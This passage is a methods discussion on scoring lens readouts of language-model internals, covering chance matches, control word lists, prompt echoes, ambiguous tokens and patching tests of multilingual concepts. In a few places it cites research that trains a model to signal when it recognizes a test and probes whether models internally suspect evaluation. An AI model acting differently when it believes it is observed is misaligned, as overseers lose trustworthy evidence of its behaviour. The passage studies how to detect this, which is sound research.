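The effect is easy to calculate for an idealized case. Suppose a model has Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the top ten tokens at each layer are a random draw. A single counted token then has a chance of 10/32,000, or about 0.03%, of being in the top ten. For $m$ counted tokens, the chance $q$ of at least one match at a layer and the chance $Q$ of at least one match anywhere in $L$ independent layers are very nearly

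$$q=1-\left(1-\frac{m}{32{,}000}\right)^{10},\qquad Q=1-(1-q)^{L}.$$

| Tokens counted | Chance of a match at one layer | Chance of a match in any of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 39% |
| 200 | 6% | 87% |

Fifty tokens is not unusual, since a dozen words make 48 when each is counted with and without a leading space and with and without a capital letter. With 50 tokens, the stricter rule of counting only the top token instead of the top ten cuts the 39% to 5%. Keeping the top ten but using only the layers between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, where Gurnee and colleagues found informative readouts, cuts the 39% to 25%.

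Readouts from neighboring layers are correlated because each layer adds only a little to the same running sum. A token that reaches the top ten at layer 14 by luck will probably still be there at layer 15, so 32 layers offer far fewer than 32 separate chances for a match. Accepted words also tend to appear together, as "flower" and "flowers" do. Both kinds of dependence make the true chance of a match lower than the formula suggests.

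Other effects raise the rate of chance matches. The logit lens can favour certain tokens on every prompt, and a set of accepted answers that contains one of them may match almost everywhere. Words related to the prompt's topic are also much more likely to appear than they would be in a random draw.

The random model fits best in the early layers, where the readouts of Wendler and colleagues were close to uniform. Every readout has a top ten, even when no token stands out, so a score based on rank could still record a match. A score based on probability would be close to zero, because 50 tokens have a combined probability of 0.0016 in a perfectly uniform readout.

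Trying many scores and reporting the best one inflates success, just as counting many tokens does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained a model to add the sign "§" to its answers when it recognized a test, then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal vectors. The AUC of 0.717 quoted earlier came from the best of 22 Jacobian-lens scores at the best of 11 positions, so some of its lead over the two-word score may be luck.

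### Word lists for wrong answers

Since no formula gives the true rate of false matches, researchers have to measure it. The usual tool is a control set, a token set for a wrong answer that they build in the same way as the real one. It should match the real set in everything except meaning that could affect the score:

| Property to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | The larger set has more chances to match |
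| Word frequency | The lens may favour common words on every prompt |
| Language | Any English word may outscore any Marathi word in the middle layers |
| Token length | A short fragment such as "fl" also picks up probability from other words |

The choice of wrong answer matters too. For "shop", an unrelated word such as "thunder" gives a measure of noise, while "school" also shows how much of the score comes from the general topic of buildings. If the set of forms for "shop" outscores "thunder" but not "school", its score reflects only the topic.

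A single control can score unusually high or low by chance, so it is better to use many. The evaluation-awareness study did this for its linear probes, which score a vector by how far it points in a chosen direction. At the position where the best probe reached its highest median AUC, that probe scored 0.661. Twelve neutral directions, with their layers chosen in the same way, averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692. The probe looks moderately successful against the usual benchmark of 0.5, but it scored below that 95th percentile. With only 12 directions the percentile is a rough estimate, but it is still a fairer comparison than 0.5.

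The same study reprints a control word list that follows the design in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To measure how strongly a model represents its situation as a test, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated nouns. The reprinted list begins with "recipe", "bicycle", "guitar", "blanket" and "kettle".

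The subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers all words together, and with 100 nouns the oddities of any one word hardly matter. The score uses averages rather than sums, so the two lists can differ in size. However, names of household objects and animals are a poor match for "fictional" and "simulation". A conversation about novels would raise "fictional" but not "kettle". Words such as "literary" and "narrative" would be a stricter and more informative control.

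Subtracting a control list also doesn't make zero the neutral value. When Gurnee and colleagues scored ordinary conversations and coding sessions, the scores centred on about 1.0, and the highest-scoring tests were two to three units higher. Without this baseline, a score of 1.0 would have looked like evidence that the model suspected a test.

Another control is to score a position where the model can't yet have the answer. In one benchmark of the evaluation-awareness study, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the "§" sign with an AUC of 0.973. At that word, the extended-list score had an AUC of 0.975. The two-word score had an AUC of 0.022, so it separated the prompts just as sharply but in the wrong direction. The model had read only one word of the question, so neither result can reflect a judgement about the whole question.

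### Shuffling the answers

A faster control than matching words by hand is to keep all the prompts and answer sets but pair them wrongly, so that the readout for "fleur" is scored against the answer set for "montagne". Across the whole test, the shuffled sets have the same sizes, frequencies, languages and token lengths as the real ones, because they are the same sets. This works best when answers are shuffled only with others of the same type, and when pairs are skipped if the reassigned answer is also correct. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times gives a range of false-match rates.

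Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they asked a model to concentrate on two things while copying an unrelated sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, a word for one was in the top ten at 46% of the tokens where a word for the other was. The figure was 53% when the researchers took the second concept's words from a different prompt, so the overlap was about what one would expect if the two appeared independently. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% in the control, so the two appeared together less often than they would have independently.

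### Choosing a threshold

The threshold of 0.1 in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* is more than 60 times the probability a uniform readout would give 50 tokens combined, so it removes nearly all the noise from the early layers. It can't remove a confident false match, such as a word copied from the prompt with a probability of 0.4. It also hides gradual rises in probability below 0.1.

Researchers can use shuffled answers to set the threshold for a particular model and lens. They record each shuffled pair's highest score at any layer, then choose the value that only 5% of the pairs exceed. If that value is 0.06, accepting any score above 0.06 at any layer will produce about 5% false matches. This method doesn't assume that layers are independent or tokens equally likely, because the shuffled scores already reflect dependence between layers and differences in token probability. Researchers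 should choose the value on practice prompts and then keep it fixed.

A 5% false-positive rate can be far too high when real cases are rare. In one comparison, Gurnee and colleagues had about 94,000 positions, and another method had flagged 198 of them as signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Their score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. But a threshold that wrongly passed 5% of the unflagged positions would produce about 4,700 false matches in the full set, against at most 198 true ones.

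Statistical tests need a similar adjustment. The Aya-23 study tested whether the input and output languages affected the probabilities of 13 languages in three models, for a total of 78 tests. At the usual 5% level, about four would come out significant by chance. The study therefore divided 5% by 78 and required a p-value below 0.0006. This correction protects against chance results, but not against a character shared by two languages, which can produce the same false match every time.

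### English in general or the English answer?

An English answer can become more probable because the model has computed it, or because English words in general are becoming more probable. The general rise can be large. In the Nynorsk test from *Language Defaults Before Content*, English function words reached a total probability of 0.47 in a middle layer.

To separate the two, one can compare the English answer with wrong English answers at the same layer. The values below are invented:

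| | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English function words, total | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "flower" | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| Average wrong English noun | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| "flower" divided by the average wrong noun | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Between layers 15 and 18, "flower" and the average wrong noun both become 20 times as probable, so the rise reflects a shift towards English rather than towards the answer. The answer appears only by layer 21, where "flower" becomes much more probable than the other nouns. The same comparison works for French or Chinese, using wrong answers in that language.

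The function-word total is a useful baseline, but copying could inflate it. The prompt in the Nynorsk test included the English source sentence. If that sentence began with "The", some of the 0.47 could come from repeating that word. Repeating the measurement with a German or Chinese source would show how much copying contributes.

The study's other experiments also suggest that English appears before the content. The researchers copied the vector at the end of a prompt that asked for English into a prompt that asked for another language. At layer 16, this made the model write in English and raised the output's character overlap with the correct English translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. A vector from a prompt about a different sentence had the same effect. From layer 17, the vector from the right sentence did better, with a gain of 36.1 points against 31.8.

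The order was the same in two other models, although the change was more gradual in Llama-3.1-8B. A scorer that treats the first rise in English words as the point where the answer appears could therefore place the answer too early.

### Words that are already in the prompt

The "fleur" prompt doesn't contain "flower", so the model can't have copied it. Many other prompts contain the answer or a word close to it, and a repetition task's prompt always contains the answer. A match that comes from copying the prompt is a prompt echo.

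An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how strong the echo can be. The researchers had the model copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and applied the Jacobian lens to the copied words. They varied how the prompt used a target concept, with five to eight phrasings for each variant. A trial counted as a match if the target ranked first at any layer and any copied position.

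On the category and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target was usually enough to produce a match, and an explicit instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target left the match rate about as high as a mention did, while calling the target irrelevant brought it well below that in every model. With no mention and no instruction, the rate was close to zero, so chance can't explain the matches. The third task, counting the characters in a line, was harder and gave less consistent results. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that were correct ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the instruction's wording.

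The target appeared in the lens readout over the copied sentence, even though that sentence had nothing to do with it. So if a word is in the prompt, its appearance in the readout is very little evidence that the model has retrieved it, even at a position far from the word.

The first safeguard is to score prompt words separately and drop any other form that shares a counted token with the prompt. For example, under the loosest token rule, "flower" is dropped when the prompt contains "fleur" because both count the token "fl". The check should cover the whole prompt, including the instructions and worked examples.

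A better safeguard is a prompt that never names the answer. Gurnee and colleagues used "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output. But "webs" might still bring up "spider" by association. A question that contains the same clues but doesn't require identifying the animal, such as how many letters "webs" has, would show how much of the score comes from association alone.

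The researchers made such a comparison using a passage that called for an adjective as the next word. When they asked for the next word, the model output "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the passage's readout. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The passage was identical both times, so copying from it can't explain the difference. The phrase "part of speech" could still have brought up grammatical terms in general. Scoring "noun" and "verb" as well would help check this.

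When a prompt has to name the correct answer, it can also name a wrong one, so that both are equally likely to appear in the readout through copying. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a history of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The readout showed "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. Because the prompt named both strategies each time, copying alone would have favoured the same words after either outcome.

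Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, separated copying from recall by putting only a wrong answer in the prompt. Their main dataset covers 27 types of fact. For example, one question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica). One version of the prompt falsely places the ridge in the Americas, while another mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. Other versions use "Dublin", which isn't a continent.

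A separate analysis of two public question sets tracked the probabilities of the true answer and the planted one through the layers. "Antarctica" isn't in the prompt, so a rise in its probability points to the model's own knowledge. A rise for "Americas" could come from the false claim or from simple repetition of a word in the prompt, and the sentence about seeds helps to tell which. If "Americas" rises just as much after that sentence, the false claim added nothing. If "Dublin" rises too, the model is copying without regard to the type of answer.

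Farahani and colleagues also varied whether the question or the added sentence came first, since models can favour words in certain positions. Two features limit what one can conclude from their readouts. They analysed only single-token names, which excludes most names. Their instructions also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so copying is probably more common in these prompts than in ordinary ones.

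### One spelling, two meanings

A word can be correct, absent from the prompt and far above its controls but still have the wrong meaning, because a token is only a spelling. The extended word list in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* includes "trial", "score" and "observed". These are reasonable signs that a model is thinking about tests, but they would also fit a conversation about a court case, a football match or birdwatching. The opposing list, for real use, includes "live" and "product", which are also ambiguous.

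Words that look the same in two languages cause false matches. The French words "pain" (bread) and "chat" (cat) are also English words. If a model has to translate a Chinese sentence about a headache into French, a scorer could count English "pain" as the French word for bread. One sample prompt in the Aya-23 study asks for the Chinese word for "book". The Japanese word is "本", but Chinese uses the same character to count books, as in "一本书" (one book). A scorer that found "本" would record Japanese, although the model might only be preparing a Chinese phrase.

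Companion words can help identify the sense. "Pain" probably means bread if it appears with "bread" and "baguette", but not if it appears with "ache" and "hurt". This isn't conclusive, since the companions may be absent or may come from the prompt. A second test is to apply the alias list for "bread" to prompts about headaches and measure how often the spelling alone produces a match. Other ambiguous aliases, such as "America", need the same tests.

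The answer list can also contain wrong senses. For a dataset of mixed-language sentences, the Aya-23 researchers used Google Translate to translate each word without its context, so a word with two meanings always got the same translation. They checked ten sentences for each of four language pairs by hand and found that 4.8% to 8.9% of the words were wrong. They didn't use this dataset for their readouts, but answer lists made the same way may have similar error rates. If one entry in 20 is wrong and the errors are independent, a list of ten words has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong entry.

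### What to publish

A paper should print every answer set and control set in full, with the exact tokens and the name of the tokenizer. The evaluation-awareness study, for example, gives all its lists in an appendix and distinguishes " evaluation", "evaluation" and " Evaluation", which it uses to build nested sets of one, two and three tokens. Reporting full results is just as important. The Aya-23 study reports that eight of 13 languages behaved differently in Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 but names only seven, and readers would need a table to tell which number is right.

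Results for each nested answer set, next to those for a matched control, show how much of an increase is real. In this invented example, a match means that any counted token reached the top ten at any layer:

| Answer set | Tokens | Prompts that match | Control matches | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected form | 2 | 31% | 1% | 30% |
| With spelling variants | 4 | 33% | 1% | 32% |
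| With synonyms and inflections | 20 | 45% | 4% | 43% |
| With translations | 60 | 82% | 19% | 78% |

The last column uses the formula $(o-c)/(1-c)$, where $o$ is the observed rate and $c$ is the control rate. It assumes that false matches are equally common whether or not the answer is present. Adding translations raises the observed rate by 37 points and the control rate by 15, and most of the gain remains after the correction. If the control rate had risen to 70%, the corrected rate would have been 40%, and the translations would have added nothing.

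Finally, people who know the languages should check a random sample of both matches and misses. Checking matches reveals echoes and wrong senses, and checking misses reveals correct forms that the list lacks. In the evaluation-awareness study, a human reviewer checked both positive and negative decisions by a language model that judged written reasoning, and agreed with 32 of 35 positive decisions and all 15 negative ones. But 15 is a small sample, and a judge whose negative decisions were wrong 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right.

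The two samples can also correct the overall result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 prompts match. The checkers find that 8 of 100 sampled matches are false, and that 15 of 100 sampled misses contain a correct form that wasn't on the list. The corrected number is $600\times0.92+400\times0.15=612$, close to the original 600 because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But they may not cancel out within each language. If most of the false matches are in English and most of the missing forms are in Marathi, the total of 612 is about right, but the comparison between the two languages is wrong.

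## Testing whether the forms share one internal representation

Adding up the probabilities of "flower", "fleur" and "花" measures one meaning only if all three words express one internal concept. The model could instead have a separate representation for each language, with several active at once. The readout could look the same in both cases, because two words can both score well from one shared component of the vector or from two unrelated components.

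Editing the vector can distinguish a shared representation from separate ones. If editing the concept through its English form also changes a Chinese answer, the two forms share something that the model uses.

### Copying a concept from one prompt into another

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 2 7B, copying activations from one run of the model into another. Their source prompt contained five German words with Italian translations, followed by the German word for "book". Their target prompt had the same layout but used French words and Chinese translations, and it ended with the French word for "lemon".

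The researchers took the vector at the last token of the source prompt after a given layer, put it in the same place in the target run, and ran the remaining layers. They then measured the probability of both concepts in both output languages, using each concept's BabelNet synonyms. They did this for each of the 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer | What the vector carried |
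|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Neither the new language nor the new concept |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The new language |
| From about 16 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The new language and the new concept |

The middle row shows that the vector carries the output language before it carries the concept. A vector copied at layer 13 already makes the model write Italian but doesn't yet contain "book", so the later layers take "lemon" from the target prompt and write it in Italian. This middle stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that those models work out the language and the concept in layers that overlap more.

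These stages fit two explanations. In the first, the model represents concept and language independently, and the last layers combine them into a word. In the second, every concept is tied to a language, so the model represents something like "the German word *Buch*" and applies a translation routine specific to the source and target languages. Pooling translations is much easier to justify under the first explanation.

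Averaging can separate them. If the vector for a concept in language $i$ is a shared part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_i$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C+z_i)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i .$$

If the forms share one representation of the concept, averaging preserves it and blurs only the language-specific parts. Under the second explanation, there is no shared part to preserve, so the model should translate badly from the average.

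For this test, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. Copying vectors from a single source prompt made the model write "book" in Chinese when they started at layer 15 or earlier. When they instead averaged the vectors from five source prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the probability of the Chinese word for "book" rose.

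Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words gave no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages, not just from averaging. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, since a word that is unclear in one language may be clear in the others. They found the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B also wrote slightly better definitions from vectors averaged across languages than from a single language.

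This is the best evidence for pooling translations, but one of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the Chinese word itself may have contributed to the gain. Repeating the test without Chinese would show how much it contributed.

The experiment also tested words that the model reads, such as "Buch" and "libro". It didn't test whether two possible outputs in one language, such as "magasin" and "boutique", express the same internal concept. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts and left out language-specific ones such as "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

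### Steering one kind of text with words from another

Wu and colleagues tested sharing by adding a vector instead of replacing one. They scaled the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the text's sentiment about as well as using "Bueno" and "Malo" or the Chinese equivalents, usually with no significant loss of fluency or relevance. English and Spanish must therefore share at least a direction for good and bad. But sentiment is so broad that "good", "cheerful" and "delicious" could all share that direction without being synonyms.

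Their arithmetic test was more specific. In expressions such as "4=1+3", they used the difference between the vectors for "three" and "two" to make the model write "2" instead of "3". They expected the model to complete the sum as "4=1+2+1", and at the best strength it did so in more than 90% of cases. This supports counting "three" and "3" as forms of one answer. The final "+1" is weaker evidence than it seems, because any model that can add could produce it from "4=1+2" alone.

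In a test with images, the edit used the same word as the expected answer, so it could have worked simply by making that word more likely. Wu and colleagues controlled for this by using pictures that contained two colours, editing the vectors for only one of them, and asking the model to name both. A general push towards "green" would have affected both answers. Tests of an answer set have the same problem. Raising "花" directly and then seeing "花" in the output does not show whether it shares a concept with "flower".

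### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

With the Jacobian lens's directions for single tokens, researchers can exchange one word for another and leave the rest of the vector alone. Gurnee and colleagues put the directions for the old and new words side by side in a matrix $V$. They worked out how much of each the vector $h$ contains, swapped the two amounts, and wrote the result back:

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

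The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If a vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited vector contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

This swap changed the answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle concept produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

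Swapping the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, so the model apparently used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In the earlier experiment, swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed a Chinese answer. This is the most direct evidence for pooling English and Chinese forms, because an edit that only favoured the word "long" would have produced English. But Gurnee and colleagues swapped both pairs together, so the result doesn't show that swapping "bigger" for "longer" alone would have changed the answer.

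They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors down into a large dictionary of directions called features, and found a single feature that matches several surface forms. Its top tokens in the Jacobian lens included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím", the start of the Spanish "límite". The feature was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write any of those words. Pooling assumes that surface forms share a direction in this way, but the example is unusual. This feature's readout was more concentrated on a few tokens than those of nearly all the others, and most features had no clear word at the top.

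To see how widely the model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to many questions. For example, after exchanging France for China, they asked for the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did.

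The failures don't show that number words lack a shared concept. Swaps mostly failed where the original word was only weakly present in the lens. The model may compute with small numbers in a format that the lens directions for "three" or "four" don't match. Wu and colleagues also successfully steered sums with number words.

Whether a swap changes the model's answer also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and internally swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was equally visible in the readout in both tasks. A swap should therefore use the same task as the score it is meant to support.

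### Readable in two places, used in one

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found a similar gap between two positions in a prompt asking Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Jacobian lens shows "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the prompt's last token from layer 23. They swapped the state for another at each position and checked whether the model gave the new state's capital. They also ran a version with countries.

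| Edit | U.S. states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens swap at the city | 92% | 98% |
| Logit-lens swap at the city | 38% | 25% |
| Jacobian-lens swap at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

Random edits never worked. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The state was readable there, but the model had computed the capital from the copy at the city's position. A scorer that counts "Texas" at both positions would correctly detect the word at each, but it would be a mistake to treat the copy at the last token as a step towards the answer.

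A swap can also fail because the lens direction misses the concept. On English–French translation and on antonyms, swapping the word in the question worked at most 7% of the time. When Zahedi and colleagues instead copied the whole vector for the new word from another prompt, the answer changed in 80% of antonym cases and 88% of translation cases, so the vector clearly contained the concept. At layer 4, the lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions, whereas it ranked country names first or second. Words with many dictionary senses did worst, probably because the Jacobian lens averages over contexts in which such a word means different things.

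This result is compatible with the successful antonym swap in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answer the model had already worked out, and did so at all positions. Zahedi and colleagues swapped the word in the question, at one position and one layer. The models also differed greatly in size.

In the fact-lookup and word tasks, every swap stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because the needed information had already passed to later tokens. The lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, too late for an edit to have an effect.

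### Evidence that languages stay apart

The strongest case against pooling across languages comes from *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. The researchers tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in the prompt's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English options were more probable. In the larger models, the options in the prompt's language were relatively more probable, and in Gemma 2 27B they overtook the English ones at layer 22.

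The more strongly a model favoured a language over English, the less accurate it tended to be in that language, and the less its ranking of the options agreed with its rankings in other languages. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the correlation between this preference and agreement was −0.9 on one set of questions but zero on another. If a model ranks the same options differently in Hindi and German, the two versions of the question can't produce an identical internal state.

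However, the prompts listed the answer options in the original language, not English, so some of the preference for that language could come from models copying the prompt. Copying alone doesn't obviously explain the difference between small and large models, unless larger models copy earlier. The link to accuracy is a correlation across languages, and the amount of training text could affect both.

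The study's interventions are more informative. For each language, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's vectors for English questions and for the same questions in that language, then added the average to its vectors while it answered new questions. Pushing Gemma 2 2B towards English increased its accuracy and its consistency with its English answers. Pushing it the other way reduced both. Larger models gained less, and Qwen 2.5 32B could become more consistent but less accurate.

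A model can share simple concepts across languages and still answer exam questions inconsistently. Dumas and colleagues saw the gain from averaging even in Llama 2 70B, but translating "book" is much easier than answering a law question. The case for pooling also varies by language. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors for most languages lay close together in the middle layers, but those for Yoruba stayed apart throughout. This is only weak evidence because it comes from a projection onto a few dimensions, but it is a good reason to test Yoruba forms separately before adding them to the total.

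### Word order before language

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the patching experiment to word order. French usually puts the noun before the adjective, and Dutch does the reverse. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a base prompt to translate "I saw the green car" into French, and copied in vectors from a prompt to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch.

Without any change, the next word was "voiture" (car). Copying vectors from layer 14 produced "verte" (green, in French), which follows Dutch word order but keeps the original language and content. Vectors from layer 17 produced "groene" (green, in Dutch), and those from layer 19 produced "rode" (red, in Dutch). Word order changed first, then language, then content in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. The word-order effect was small, however, raising the probability of words like "verte" by at most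 0.10, and by almost nothing in mGPT, a smaller multilingual model.

The target language's word order affects which English word belongs in the answer set. When Llama 3 translated the German "den roten Apfel" (the red apple) into French, the English word in its middle layers was "apple", not "red", because French puts the noun before the adjective here. An answer set based on the German order would contain "red" and miss the answer. In mGPT, no English words appeared, so an English answer set would match nothing.

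The study also traced word order to individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In Llama 3, one head accounted for most of the effect. The researchers replaced its activity during a translation into French with its average activity during translation into another language. The average from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, changed the prediction little. The German average shifted the prediction towards an adjective without making German words more likely. The head's average vectors were no more alike for languages with the same word order than for languages with different ones. Two languages can evidently share a function without having similar vectors, so cosine similarity can't replace an intervention when deciding what to pool.

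### A check before pooling

These results suggest a test that a researcher can run on a sample of prompts for each model and type of answer:

1. Choose prompts where the expected output differs from the form being tested. To test "flower", use a prompt that asks for Chinese.
2. At the layers and position that the score uses, swap that form for a matching form of another concept, such as "flower" for "mountain". Check whether the output changes from "花" to "山".
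3. Repeat this for each form or group of forms, one at a time.
4. Make random edits of the same size, to see how often the answer changes by accident.
5. Copy the whole vector from a prompt about the other concept, to see how often any edit at that place can succeed.

Suppose that 50 prompts give these invented results:

| Edit | Output changes to "山" |
|---|---|
| "flower" to "mountain" | 34 |
| German "Blume" to "Berg" | 31 |
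| "blossom" to "peak" | 6 |
| Random edit | 0 |
| Whole vector copied | 45 |

"Flower" and "Blume" can share a total, since both swaps work nearly as often as copying the whole vector. "Blossom" needs a second test, because the lens may have a poor direction for it, or "peak" may be a poor match for "mountain". The researcher can run a prompt asking for a translation of "blossom" and copy that word's vector into a prompt about mountains, at the position of the word to be translated. If the output becomes "花" about as often as it does with the vector for "flower", the two words are interchangeable for this task and can share a total. If it doesn't, "blossom" should have its own line in the results.

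If copying the whole vector also fails, the test doesn't show whether the forms share a representation. The model may have already moved the information to another token, or not yet brought it to this one, so the researcher should try other layers and positions before splitting the set.

The forms in a set remain correct answers after the set is split. "Blossom" can still pass the substitution test, and its probability still shows that a correct word is readable. But that probability shouldn't be added to the probability of "flower" in a score meant to measure the strength of one internal concept.
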